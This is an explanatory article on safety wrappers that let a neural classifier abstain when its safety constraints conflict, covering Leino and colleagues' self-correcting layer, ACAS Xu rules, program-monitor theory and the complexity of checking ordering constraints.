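# Abstention in safety-constrained classifiers: when a model should give no answer because no safe output exists

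## What does it mean for a classifier to give no answer, and what is a safety constraint?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers return a class for every input, but some can abstain, which means giving no prediction. Engineers want abstention for two separate reasons. Sometimes the best answer is too likely to be wrong. At other times, the system must obey fixed safety rules that contradict each other on some input, so every possible answer breaks at least one of them. Research on abstaining when the answer is uncertain goes back at least to 1970. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) addresses contradictory rules for neural networks, which are classifiers built from layers of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from examples.

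### Scores, classes and the symbol ⊥

A classifier with n numerical inputs and m classes is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ. It takes n numbers and returns m raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

Suppose a courier firm has trained a classifier on past shipments to assign each parcel to air, road or sea. For one parcel, the logits might be 4.1 for air, 2.7 for road and −0.3 for sea, so the prediction is air. The figure 4.1 is not a probability and means little by itself. Multiplying all three logits by ten would keep them in the same order, with air first, road second and sea third, so the prediction would not change.

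A function of this kind always gives an answer. To allow for no answer, Leino and colleagues add the symbol ⊥ (read "bottom") to the set of possible outputs, so that the function becomes f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {⊥}. In their construction, a separate check on the input and the rules decides when the function returns ⊥. The symbol is not a fourth class beside air, road and sea, because it has no logit to compare with theirs and no training example carries it as a label.

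### Safety constraints

A safety constraint P ⟹ Q requires that if a condition P holds of the input, a condition Q holds of the output. The courier might have the rule "if the parcel contains lithium batteries, air must not have the highest score". If P is false, any output satisfies the constraint. A constraint is active at an input if P is true of that input, so a parcel of books does not activate the battery rule.

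P can be any condition that a computer can decide for a given input. Leino and colleagues are much stricter about Q, which may contain only comparisons of the form "class i scores below class j", joined by "and" and "or". Their name for a constraint of this type is a safe-ordering constraint. The battery rule fits the mould:

y_air < y_road or y_air < y_sea

The rule requires at least one of the other two routes to score higher than air. The language doesn't need a word for "not", because Leino and colleagues assume that no two logits are equal. Denying that air scores below road is therefore the same as saying that road scores below air.

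They let Q depend only on the order of the logits because training does not calibrate logits to any particular scale. A rule requiring a score to stay below a fixed number would therefore depend on a quantity with no settled meaning. The restriction does exclude some rules that engineers have written, including one in the aviation example below.

Now give the courier another rule: next-day parcels must go by air. As a constraint on the scores, that is

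y_road < y_air and y_sea < y_air

Any scores that put road or sea on top meet the constraints for a box of batteries with no deadline, and any that put air on top meet them for next-day books. A next-day box of batteries activates both rules, so air must score above both road and sea and also below at least one of them, which is impossible. The constraints are unsatisfiable at this input, meaning that no output meets them all, although they are satisfiable at the other two.

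Whether the constraints can be satisfied at an input depends only on the constraints and the input. A better network or a larger training set would therefore still leave the next-day batteries without a safe output, and only a change to the rules or the parcel could help.

Two rules can conflict at a single input. Leino and colleagues give an example with one numerical input x and two classes. Class 1 must outscore class 0 when x is at most 0.5, and class 0 must outscore class 1 when x is at least 0.5. The rules conflict only at x = 0.5, and changing "at most" to "less than" in the first rule would remove the conflict. Two rules that require opposite orderings and have no input condition conflict at every input. Leino and colleagues remark that a meaningful specification ought to be satisfiable for all inputs. The definition of a constraint doesn't enforce this, though, and somebody writing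 the battery rule may never have read the next-day rule.

### Safety wrappers

Ordinary training fits a network to examples but doesn't guarantee that its outputs will satisfy a stated rule on new inputs. One remedy is a safety wrapper, a layer that runs each time the network does. It receives the input and the logits, tests the active constraints, and changes the output only if the constraints fail. For the undated box of batteries with logits 4.1, 2.7 and −0.3, it could swap the first two logits, which makes road the top class and satisfies the rule.

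Similar devices are common in control engineering, where the output is a command to a machine. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes a family of "post-hoc safety filters" that enforce constraints after the prediction, usually outside the model. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a network proposes a command and the layer behind it always returns a permitted one. The layer can do this because it starts its calculation from a point that already meets the constraints, so the set of permitted outputs is never empty. A wrapper for arbitrary safe-ordering constraints has no such starting point, so it returns ⊥ when no output is permitted.

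Leino and colleagues count ⊥ (no answer) as compatible with every constraint, because an output that ranks nothing cannot rank anything wrongly. A wrapper that always returns ⊥ is therefore safe but useless. To rule this out, they allow ⊥ only on inputs where the constraints cannot be satisfied.

### ACAS Xu, the standard example

Much of the research on safety rules for neural classifiers uses ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu), a system designed for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to improve on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system now in airliners. The Xa and Xo variants serve manned fixed-wing aircraft, while Xu serves large unmanned aircraft and sXu small ones (*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2025). EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, published the minimum requirements for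 ACAS Xu equipment in December 2020 (*Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu*, 2020).

The relevant part gives one of five horizontal advisories about one other aircraft, the intruder. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is necessary. "Weak left" and "weak right" are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns at 3 degrees per second.

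Engineers computed the scores for these advisories in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing actions step by step when the results are uncertain, and solved it for a grid of possible situations to produce a lookup table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a grid of 120 million points over seven quantities. With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up just over 2 GB, even after a 180-fold thinning of the original. Julian and colleagues wanted a version below 120 MB that could run on old aircraft computers, because certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Memory is still limited. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite 512 MB for the latest variants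 of one flight management computer.

Julian and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks. They first tried a single large network, but it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they split the job among 45 small ones. Two of the seven quantities determine which network is used: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine. The selected network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB.

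*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a method for proving facts about neural networks, lists ten rules that these collision-avoidance networks should obey. The third rule, now a stock example, is that "clear of conflict" must not have the best score if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The input condition is a range for each of the five inputs.

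| Input | Range in which the rule is active |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite |
| Speed of the aircraft | at least 980 feet per second |
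| Speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

At those speeds the two aircraft cover the distance between them in under a second. In the original networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Leino and colleagues reverse this to follow the usual convention that the highest score is best, so the output condition requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than at least one of the other four advisories.

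That condition excludes one piece of advice but does not specify the right one. A network that ranked weak left first would satisfy the rule even where the table prescribes strong right. Leino and colleagues find that many rules written by experts are of this sort, and the correct turn has to be learned from the training data. A wrapper that enforces the rule can stop the network from reporting a clear sky, but it cannot supply the manoeuvre that the network failed to learn.

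Other rules concern more than which advisory ranks first. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu works with a weighted set of situations the aircraft might be in. It adds up each advisory's scores over the whole set and issues the one with the best total. An advisory that comes second in every situation can therefore win overall, so it makes sense to constrain the lower ranks too. Under Katz and colleagues' second rule, for example, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Nine of their ten rules are safe-ordering constraints, and the other limits the score itself.

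Katz and colleagues proved that the third rule holds in all 42 networks to which they applied it. But Leino and colleagues found that 36 of the 45 networks break at least one rule that applies to them. Katz and colleagues also found that 35 networks break the second rule, but they accepted this behaviour, which they attributed to a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

The networks are also research stand-ins. ACAS Xu itself runs on certified tables, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of situations where it calls for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns, but they used their single large network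 and a smaller table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The lower figures still show that a high overall average can hide poor agreement on turns.

Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten rules against the tables themselves. The head-on rule holds in all five tables, one for each previous advisory, but four of the other rules fail in at least one table. A safety constraint describes the behavior somebody wanted, and the reference system that the networks imitate may violate it. Where a table violates a rule, a wrapper that enforces the rule will override a network that copied the table correctly.

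### Two reasons to stay silent

The next-day box of batteries is an example of abstaining because no permitted output exists. The conclusion follows logically from the specification and involves no probabilities, so it would hold even if the network had matched the firm's past decisions perfectly.

A sorting machine that reads handwritten postcodes may encounter a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. No rule forbids either reading, but the machine sets the letter aside for a clerk because its best guess is probably not good enough. This is a statistical judgement based on how often such guesses have been wrong and what a misdirected letter costs. Researchers call the ability to decline in this way a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and mentions medical diagnosis as a typical use, with doubtful cases going to a human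 expert. The classic rule for when to reject, published by C. K. Chow in 1970, also weighs the consequences of an error against those of declining.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two sources of doubt. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot tell the classes apart in some region of inputs, as with the 1 and the 7. More data may not help there, because the ink on the envelope may not show which digit was meant. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data, for example because a sensor has broken or someone designed the input to mislead the classifier.

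A classifier returns the same output whether it abstains because the rules clash or because its confidence is low. Hendrickx and colleagues also define a model that returns either a prediction or one special symbol, and the symbol does not indicate the reason for abstaining. A better model or a second opinion from the clerk may reduce uncertainty. Neither will resolve a clash of rules, because the clerk who picks up the next-day batteries has no permitted route to choose either, unless somebody has the authority to waive a rule. Each condition can also occur without the other, since a network can give a high-confidence prediction on an input where the constraints are unsatisfiable and be close to guessing where every class is allowed.

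## When may a safety wrapper output nothing?

A safety wrapper may output nothing on exactly the inputs for which no safe output exists. Leino and colleagues formalize this rule as two conditions, safety and forewarning. They add a third property, transparency, which prevents the wrapper from changing predictions unnecessarily.

### The definition

Their Definition 1 gives the grammar of safe-ordering constraints, which the courier's rules already follow. Here y is a vector of logits, y_i is the score of class i, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

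| Part | Form |
|---|---|
| Input condition P | any condition on x that a computer can decide |
| Single comparison q | y_i < y_j |
| Output condition Q | q, or Q ∧ Q, or Q ∨ Q |
| Constraint φ | a pair ⟨P, Q⟩ |
| Set of constraints Φ | a list of such pairs, possibly empty |

An output y satisfies a constraint φ at an input x, written φ(x, y), if P(x) ⟹ Q(y). Φ(x, y) means that y satisfies every constraint in the list at x.

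Definition 2 describes a procedure that takes the constraints Φ and a network f and builds a wrapped network, f^Φ. Leino and colleagues call the procedure a self-correcting transformer, or a "self-repairing" transformer in another version of the paper. It is unrelated to the transformer architecture used in language models. The wrapped network returns either a vector of logits or ⊥, and it must meet two conditions at every input x.

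Safety: (∃y. Φ(x, y)) ⟹ Φ(x, f^Φ(x))

Forewarning: f^Φ(x) = ⊥ ⟺ ∀y. ¬Φ(x, y)

The safety condition requires the wrapped network's output to satisfy the constraints at x whenever some possible output does. Forewarning requires the wrapped network to return ⊥ at x if and only if every possible output violates some constraint.

The wrapped network satisfies Φ on every input because ⊥ is defined to satisfy every constraint. Where a safe vector exists, the safety condition guarantees that the output satisfies Φ. Where none exists, forewarning requires the wrapper to output ⊥. If ⊥ counted as a violation, no wrapper could satisfy the courier's rules for a next-day box of batteries. However, ⊥ satisfies Φ only by convention, and an aircraft that receives no advisory may still be in danger.

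In both conditions, y must range only over logit vectors. If y could also be ⊥, "every y violates some constraint" would be false at every input, so forewarning would rule out abstention.

Under the same convention, the wrapper that returns ⊥ for every input, written λx.⊥, satisfies the safety condition whatever the constraints are. But it fails forewarning when it returns ⊥ for a parcel of books, for which any ordering of air, road and sea is safe. λx.⊥ meets the definition only if the constraints conflict at every input, and then it is the only wrapper that does.

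"If and only if" combines two implications, and both are needed. The first, that the wrapper returns ⊥ only if no safe output exists, rules out λx.⊥ and every milder form of needless abstention. The second is that the wrapper returns ⊥ whenever no safe output exists. Without the second, a wrapper could return anything for the next-day batteries, even the network's own forbidden answer, because the safety condition applies only where some output is safe. Forewarning also prevents the wrapper from picking the lesser violation, even if breaking the next-day rule would cost the courier a refund and breaking the battery rule could destroy an aircraft.

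Whether the constraints conflict does not depend on the network, so ⊥ means that the rules conflict, and you can't infer the network's confidence from it. Low confidence is never a reason to abstain. If road is the only permitted route, the wrapper must return road, even if the network gave it the lowest score.

### Two constraints that clash at one point

In this notation, the two rules from Leino and colleagues that conflict only at x = 0.5 are

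⟨x ≤ 0.5, y_0 < y_1⟩ and ⟨x ≥ 0.5, y_1 < y_0⟩

Suppose that a rather lazy network returns the logits (2, 1) for every input, so it always predicts class 0.

| Input | Active output conditions | Does a safe output exist? | Output of the wrapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | y_0 < y_1 | yes | class 1 on top, for example (1, 2) |
| x = 0.5 | y_0 < y_1 and y_1 < y_0 | no | ⊥ |
| x = 0.7 | y_1 < y_0 | yes | class 0 on top, for example (2, 1) unchanged |

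At x = 0.4999 the wrapped network must output class 1, and at x = 0.5001 it must output class 0. If x varies continuously, it will almost never equal 0.5 exactly, but a sensor that reports in steps of 0.1 could often produce that value.

An engineer might also want the system to abstain near 0.5, where a small measurement error changes the required answer. Forewarning forbids this unless the constraints themselves require it, so designers have to write the zone of abstention into the rules. For example, they could change the input conditions to x ≤ 0.51 and x ≥ 0.49. The two rules would then conflict from 0.49 to 0.51, and the wrapper would abstain throughout that interval.

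The example is also extreme because it has only two classes and a constraint active at every input, so the rules determine every prediction and the network has no influence. Most specifications leave some predictions undetermined, which raises the question of how closely the wrapper should follow the network.

### Keeping the network's prediction

Definition 2 by itself doesn't require the wrapper to use the network's scores. For a parcel of books, a wrapper could ignore the scores and return sea every time. It would meet both conditions, because sea is safe and the wrapper has not abstained, but the courier would get no benefit from what the network learned.

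Leino and colleagues therefore add transparency. Let F(x) be the class that the original network predicts and F^Φ(x) the class that the wrapped one predicts. The expression argmax y stands for the class with the highest score in y. A wrapper is transparent if, for all constraints, networks and inputs,

(∃y. Φ(x, y) ∧ argmax y = F(x)) ⟹ F^Φ(x) = F(x)

Transparency requires the wrapped network to keep the original network's predicted class if any safe output has that class on top. For books, it must keep whatever route the network chose. No safe output has air on top for an undated box of batteries, so if the network would send the box by air, transparency doesn't restrict the wrapper's choice, and it may choose road or sea.

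Transparency leads to a guarantee about accuracy. Let F^O(x) be the correct class for x, as an all-knowing "oracle" classifier would give it. The accuracy-preservation theorem assumes that the wrapper is transparent and that safety never forbids the correct class:

for every x, ∃y. Φ(x, y) ∧ argmax y = F^O(x)

It concludes that wherever the original network is correct, the wrapped network is correct too:

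for every x, F(x) = F^O(x) ⟹ F^Φ(x) = F^O(x)

Let x be an input where F(x) = F^O(x). By assumption, some safe y has F^O(x) as its top class. Since this class is also F(x), transparency gives F^Φ(x) = F(x) = F^O(x).

The wrapper may replace a wrong answer with another wrong answer or, by luck, with the correct one, but it never changes a correct answer. Because this holds for every input, the wrapper cannot lower accuracy on any dataset, even one very unlike the training set.

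The theorem assumes that the safety constraints permit the correct class at every input. This assumption fails for the next-day batteries, where no output satisfies the constraints. When it does hold, a safe output exists at every input and the wrapper never abstains, so the theorem as stated covers only systems that don't need ⊥. However, the proof uses the assumption only at the input in question, so the guarantee also holds at any individual input where the constraints permit the correct class.

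The assumption can fail even when no rules conflict. If the courier's records include batteries that went by air before the battery rule existed, the recorded "correct" class for those boxes is air. The wrapper will change that answer, and measured accuracy will drop because the rule is working as intended. In aviation, Boniol and colleagues found that some ACAS Xu rules fail in the lookup tables themselves. Where such a rule forbids the advisory that the table ranks first, either the rule or the table must be wrong.

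### Accurate but unsafe, safe but wrong

A network can classify an input correctly and still violate a safety constraint, because accuracy depends only on the highest-scoring class, while a constraint can apply to any part of the ranking of classes.

Leino and colleagues show this with the second ACAS Xu rule. It applies when the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, flying at no more than 60 feet per second. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Suppose the network returns these scores and weak left is the correct advisory.

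| Advisory | Network's score | A safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 140 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 300 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The network correctly predicts weak left, but its output breaks the rule because "clear of conflict" ranks last. Swapping the scores for "clear of conflict" and strong left makes the output safe and leaves weak left on top. Because this safe output exists, a transparent wrapper has to keep weak left.

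This combination can be very common. Leino and colleagues also tested their wrapper on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. A network that correctly recognises an oak but ranks "forest" above "willow" violates this constraint, because forest is in a different group from the trees. The unwrapped network broke the constraints on about 98% of inputs. The wrapper removed all of these violations without reducing accuracy, since it only had to rearrange the scores below the top one.

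Where the eighth ACAS Xu rule applies, the predicted advisory must be either "clear of conflict" or weak left. A prediction of weak left is then safe but incorrect if the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". If the correct advisory were strong right, every safe output would be wrong, and the wrapper would have to replace a correct prediction with an incorrect one. Leino and colleagues accept this and give safety priority.

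Their experiments did not test that priority. They wrapped all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which had broken at least one rule, and measured 100% accuracy for every wrapped network. But they had derived the correct labels from the original networks' predictions, so the originals also scored 100% and any changed prediction would have counted as an error. The result means only that no test input forced the wrapper to change the top class. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that inputs elsewhere in the input space violate the eighth rule. In a second experiment, on predicting collisions between two vehicles, accuracy again stayed the same and no test input violated a constraint.

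Like the wrapper, ART, a method that penalises unsafe behaviour during training, produced 45 safe ACAS Xu networks. But it reduced accuracy by nearly six percentage points, even on the networks that were already safe. The labels favour the wrapper here, because a retrained network loses points wherever it differs from the original, even where the original was wrong. Still, transparency by definition rules out such a loss on networks that needed no correction.

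### Origins in computer security

The idea of correcting an output while leaving good behaviour alone comes from research on program monitors, which sit between an untrusted program and the machine and inspect each action before it takes effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the policies that a system can enforce by watching a program run. Schneider's monitors can only halt the program. They can enforce "nothing bad ever happens" policies, such as a ban on opening a private file, where no later action can undo a violation.

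In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker treated the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. They modelled it as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads actions, and compared four types.

| Type of monitor | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | halt the program |
| Suppression automaton | halt the program or drop individual actions |
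| Insertion automaton | halt the program or add actions |
| Edit automaton | halt the program, drop actions or add them |

In one example, customers at a market may take apples and pay for them in either order, but must do both. When a customer takes two apples before paying, a truncation automaton cannot allow the action, because the customer may never pay, and cannot halt the program without ruining an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold the action back. If the customer then pays for two apples, it releases both actions together. If the next action is anything else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

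Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. Suppose the program attempts a sequence of actions σ and the monitor emits τ. Soundness means that τ must satisfy the policy. Transparency means that if σ already satisfied the policy, τ must be equivalent to σ, though not necessarily identical. For example, closing a file twice may have the same effect as closing it once.

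They also note that if enforcement requires only soundness, not transparency, a monitor that emits nothing, whatever the program does, can enforce any policy, "but often not in a useful manner". This monitor is the counterpart of λx.⊥. It is sound because they assume that the empty sequence obeys every policy, just as Leino and colleagues assume that ⊥ satisfies every constraint.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Of the "nothing bad ever happens" policies that a computer can check, the only one that no sound monitor can enforce is the policy that counts every sequence as a violation, including the empty one, because even outputting nothing violates it. A classifier with conflicting constraints would be in the same position if ⊥ also counted as a violation.

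### What the classifier version adds

The safety condition corresponds to soundness, and ⊥ corresponds to the empty sequence. Forewarning has no counterpart in the two requirements on monitors.

Transparency prevents a monitor from always outputting nothing, but it only protects runs that obey the policy from the start. Once a program attempts something forbidden, the monitor may discard everything that follows, even if a small edit would have been enough. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits Bielova and co-authors with noticing that the two requirements leave open how far a monitor may alter an invalid run. They proposed adding predictability to prevent arbitrary changes. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) likewise calls transparency relatively weak, because it disregards systems that violate the policy, and adds "eventual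 transparency" as a requirement.

Forewarning closes part of this gap for classifiers. A wrapper could return ⊥ whenever the constraints forbid the network's top class. For the undated batteries, it would reject air and abstain. Abstaining is safe by convention, and the wrapper is also transparent, because no safe output has air on top. It works like an ordinary security monitor that halts on a violation. The only requirement it fails is forewarning, because road and sea were both available.

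The classifier version of transparency also covers more cases than the original version for monitors. In the example with weak left, the network's output broke a rule, so the monitors' version would not apply. The classifier version still protects the prediction, because some safe output has weak left on top.

In return, it protects less of the output. A transparent wrapper need only preserve the top class, whereas a transparent monitor must preserve the meaning of an entire valid run. The wrapper requirement is not a special case of the monitor requirement, even if we treat outputs with the same top class as equivalent, because Ligatti and colleagues require a policy to accept both or reject both of any two equivalent sequences. In the weak-left example, the two columns of scores have the same top class, but only one satisfies the rule.

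A wrapper also has an easier task than a monitor in one respect. It receives all the scores before it has to release any, so it can determine whether any safe ordering exists. The monitor in the apple market has to handle the first action without information about whether the customer will pay.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies soundness and transparency to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like send email or transfer money. A gate inspects each proposed action and can allow it, block it or substitute another. Blocking replaces the action with ⊥, which has no outside effect and so never adds a violation. The gate is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a sequence that obeys the policy.

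Many of these actions are irreversible, which rules out the method used in the apple market example. Ray considers the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks it, it may disrupt a sequence that would have obeyed the policy.

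Constant abstention is again possible when the gate relies on a fallible judge, such as one that detects personal data in emails. Such a gate can have a statistical guarantee that it will miss few violations, but it can meet that guarantee by blocking everything. Ray therefore also measures how often the gate interferes with actions that comply. The framework has no equivalent of forewarning. A gate may block an email that contains personal data even if it could have sent a redacted version, because substitution is optional.

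## How does a wrapper work out that no safe output exists?

To meet the forewarning requirement, a wrapper has to determine whether any ordering of the classes satisfies the constraints that are active at a given input. Leino and colleagues do this with a self-correcting layer after the last layer of a trained network. It goes through the possible ways of satisfying the constraints until it finds one without a contradiction, then reorders the network's logits to fit. If every way contains a contradiction, it returns ⊥. The layer uses only the input, the logits and the constraints, so it can be added to a network of any size or design.

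### Turning the rules into a list of alternatives

The layer first checks the network's output against the constraints. If the output satisfies them, the layer returns it unchanged and doesn't need to look for contradictions, because the output itself proves that a safe ordering exists.

If the output breaks a constraint, the layer collects the active constraints and joins their output conditions with "and". For a next-day box of batteries, the courier's two rules give

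(air < road or air < sea) and (road < air and sea < air)

where "air < road" is short for y_air < y_road. The layer then rewrites this as a list of alternatives, taking one option from each constraint in every possible combination. Within an alternative, only "and" joins the comparisons. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. The batteries have two alternatives:

- air < road and road < air and sea < air
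- air < sea and road < air and sea < air

An output satisfies the constraints if and only if it satisfies at least one alternative in full.

Before testing the alternatives, the layer sorts them so that those that could let the network's predicted class keep the highest score come first. An alternative qualifies if none of its comparisons puts the predicted class below another class. For example, the second ACAS Xu rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, so "clear of conflict" must outscore at least one of the other four advisories, which gives four alternatives. If the network predicts weak left, the alternative "weak left < clear of conflict" goes to the end of the list, because weak left would no longer have the highest score.

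This sorting makes the layer transparent. The layer accepts the first alternative that works, so it changes the predicted class only after every alternative that could have kept that class has failed.

### Finding a contradiction

The layer represents each alternative as a directed graph. Each class is a point, and each comparison is an arrow from the class that must score higher to the class that must score lower, so "air < road" is an arrow from road to air. A class with no arrow pointing to it is a root, and nothing in the alternative prevents it from scoring highest.

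An alternative is satisfiable if and only if its graph has no cycle (a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point). A cycle through air would require air to outscore a class that, directly or through other classes, outscores air. Air would then have to outscore itself, which is impossible.

If there is no cycle, the graph must have a root. Otherwise you could keep following arrows backwards from any class, and because the number of classes is finite, you would eventually revisit one, which would make a cycle. Placing a root first, deleting it and its arrows, and repeating this with the remaining classes until none are left gives an ordering that satisfies every comparison.

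For the next-day batteries, one alternative has arrows in both directions between air and road, and the other has arrows in both directions between air and sea. Both graphs contain a cycle, so the layer returns ⊥. If the box has no deadline, the first alternative is just "air < road". Its graph has one arrow and no cycle, so the layer corrects the scores.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer satisfies both the safety condition and forewarning. The proof works because every step is exact. The list of alternatives is logically equivalent to the active constraints, and the cycle test always correctly determines whether an alternative is satisfiable. A wrapper that returned ⊥ after reaching a time limit would lose the guarantee, because an untested alternative might be satisfiable.

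### Three rules that clash only together

Suppose the courier also has these three rules:

- For fragile goods, road must score below air.
- For flammable liquids, air must score below sea.
- For perishable goods, sea must score below road.

Any two of them are compatible, and each pair allows exactly one ordering.

| Parcel | Active comparisons | Safe ordering, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile and flammable | road < air, air < sea | sea, air, road |
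| Flammable and perishable | air < sea, sea < road | road, sea, air |
| Perishable and fragile | sea < road, road < air | air, road, sea |
| All three | road < air, air < sea, sea < road | none |

A glass bottle of an alcohol-based medicine that spoils quickly activates all three rules. Suppose the network's logits are 4.1 for air, 2.7 for road and −0.3 for sea. Air outscores sea, which breaks the rule on flammable liquids, so the layer starts its search. None of the rules contains an "or", so there is only one alternative. Its arrows run from air to road, road to sea and sea back to air. The layer finds this cycle and returns ⊥.

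Testing the three rules two at a time would reveal no conflict. No single rule causes the conflict by itself, since dropping any of the three would give the medicine a safe route. Cycles can also be longer. With 20 classes, 20 rules could form a cycle that disappears if you remove any one of them, so the layer has to check the whole graph.

### Rearranging the scores

When an alternative passes the cycle test, the layer sorts the classes topologically, so that every arrow points from an earlier class to a later one. It then gives the network's highest score to the first class, the next highest to the second, and so on.

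Leino and colleagues illustrate this with the weak-left example, where the network's scores are [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] and "clear of conflict" must not come last. They suppose the search has selected the alternative "weak right < clear of conflict". Its graph has one arrow, from "clear of conflict" to weak right, so every advisory except weak right is a root.

If the network's top class is a root, the sort must put it first, so weak left stays first. The only other requirement is that "clear of conflict" come before weak right, and Leino and colleagues choose one of the orders that meet it.

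| Advisory | Network's score | Place in the new order | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | third | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | first | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | fourth | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | fifth | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | second | 500 |

The corrected output is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. It contains the same five numbers, but three of them now belong to different advisories.

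Other results would also be valid. The sorting procedure in Leino and colleagues' appendix would turn the same scores into [140, 900, 100, 300, 500]. The earlier swap of "clear of conflict" and strong left changes the original order less than either result, but it satisfies a different alternative. The layer is designed to preserve the original order within the alternative it accepts. But the sort that orders the list of alternatives only has to take the top class into account, so the layer may accept an alternative that changes the lower ranks more than necessary.

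ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the highest total score across many possible situations. The layer enforces the rules in each situation separately, so the totals can still violate them. For example, "clear of conflict" could rank second in every situation, which the head-on rule allows, and still have the highest total.

### What it costs to rule everything out

Leino and colleagues give the worst-case running time of the layer as

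O(log(m) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_α + m log(m))

Here m is the number of classes, α is the number of constraints, and p_i is the number of alternatives in constraint i. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, and the O means that it ignores constant factors. The product p₁ · p₂ · … · p_α is the greatest possible length of the combined list. One cycle test takes log(m) time, and the topological sort takes m log(m) time.

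A computer can store a graph as a matrix and look for cycles by squaring the matrix repeatedly. Each squaring doubles the length of the routes covered, so seven squarings are enough for 100 classes. The log(m) figure generously counts each matrix multiplication as one step, however large the matrices are. This suits graphics processors, which do much of the multiplication in parallel. On an ordinary processor, a test would take longer as the number of arrows grew.

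The product can grow quickly. Four active constraints with four alternatives each make 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and ten make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. When a safe output exists, the layer stops at the first satisfiable combination, which may be near the front of the list. It can return ⊥ only after ruling out every combination, so abstention is the slowest outcome when the list is long. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Leino and colleagues do not time abstentions separately. If each test took a microsecond, ruling out the longer list would take about a second, and any fallback could start only after that.

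The inference doesn't hold for a very short list. With the perishable medicine, the layer tests one graph and returns ⊥ without sorting anything, so abstaining should be quicker than making a correction.

If a system has few classes, a wrapper can check every possible ordering of them instead of using the long list. ACAS Xu's five advisories have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings, so a wrapper could check each one against the active constraints, even if there were ten constraints and a million combinations. But the number of orderings also grows quickly with the number of classes. Eight classes have 40,320 orderings, and for 100 classes the number has 158 digits.

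### Why no shortcut works for all rules

Leino and colleagues point out that deciding whether general ordering constraints can be satisfied is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one efficiently in every case. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all of them.

They cite Guttmann and Maucher, in *Variations on an Ordering Theme with Constraints*, who discuss a problem called betweenness. It supplies a set of items and a list of triples, and asks for an ordering in which the middle item of each triple falls between the other two. Betweenness is NP-complete. Its condition also fits the grammar of safe-ordering constraints, since *A complexity dichotomy for poset constraint satisfaction* (2016) writes it as

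(x < y and y < z) or (z < y and y < x)

Each triple has two alternatives, so 30 triples produce over a billion combinations.

Some common rules are much easier. Guttmann and Maucher give an algorithm for constraints of the form "c comes before a or c comes before b", together with simple comparisons. The courier's battery rule has this form. The algorithm builds the ordering from the top score downwards. At each step, it looks for a class that no remaining constraint requires to score below another remaining class, puts it in the highest free place, and crosses off the constraints this satisfies. If no class qualifies, no ordering satisfies all the constraints.

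For the next-day batteries, the algorithm stops at the first step. Road and sea must both score below air, and air must score below at least one of them, so none of the three can rank first. The algorithm finds this conflict without listing any alternatives, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of classes and constraints. The method also works when the "or" covers more than two classes, as in the head-on rule for ACAS Xu.

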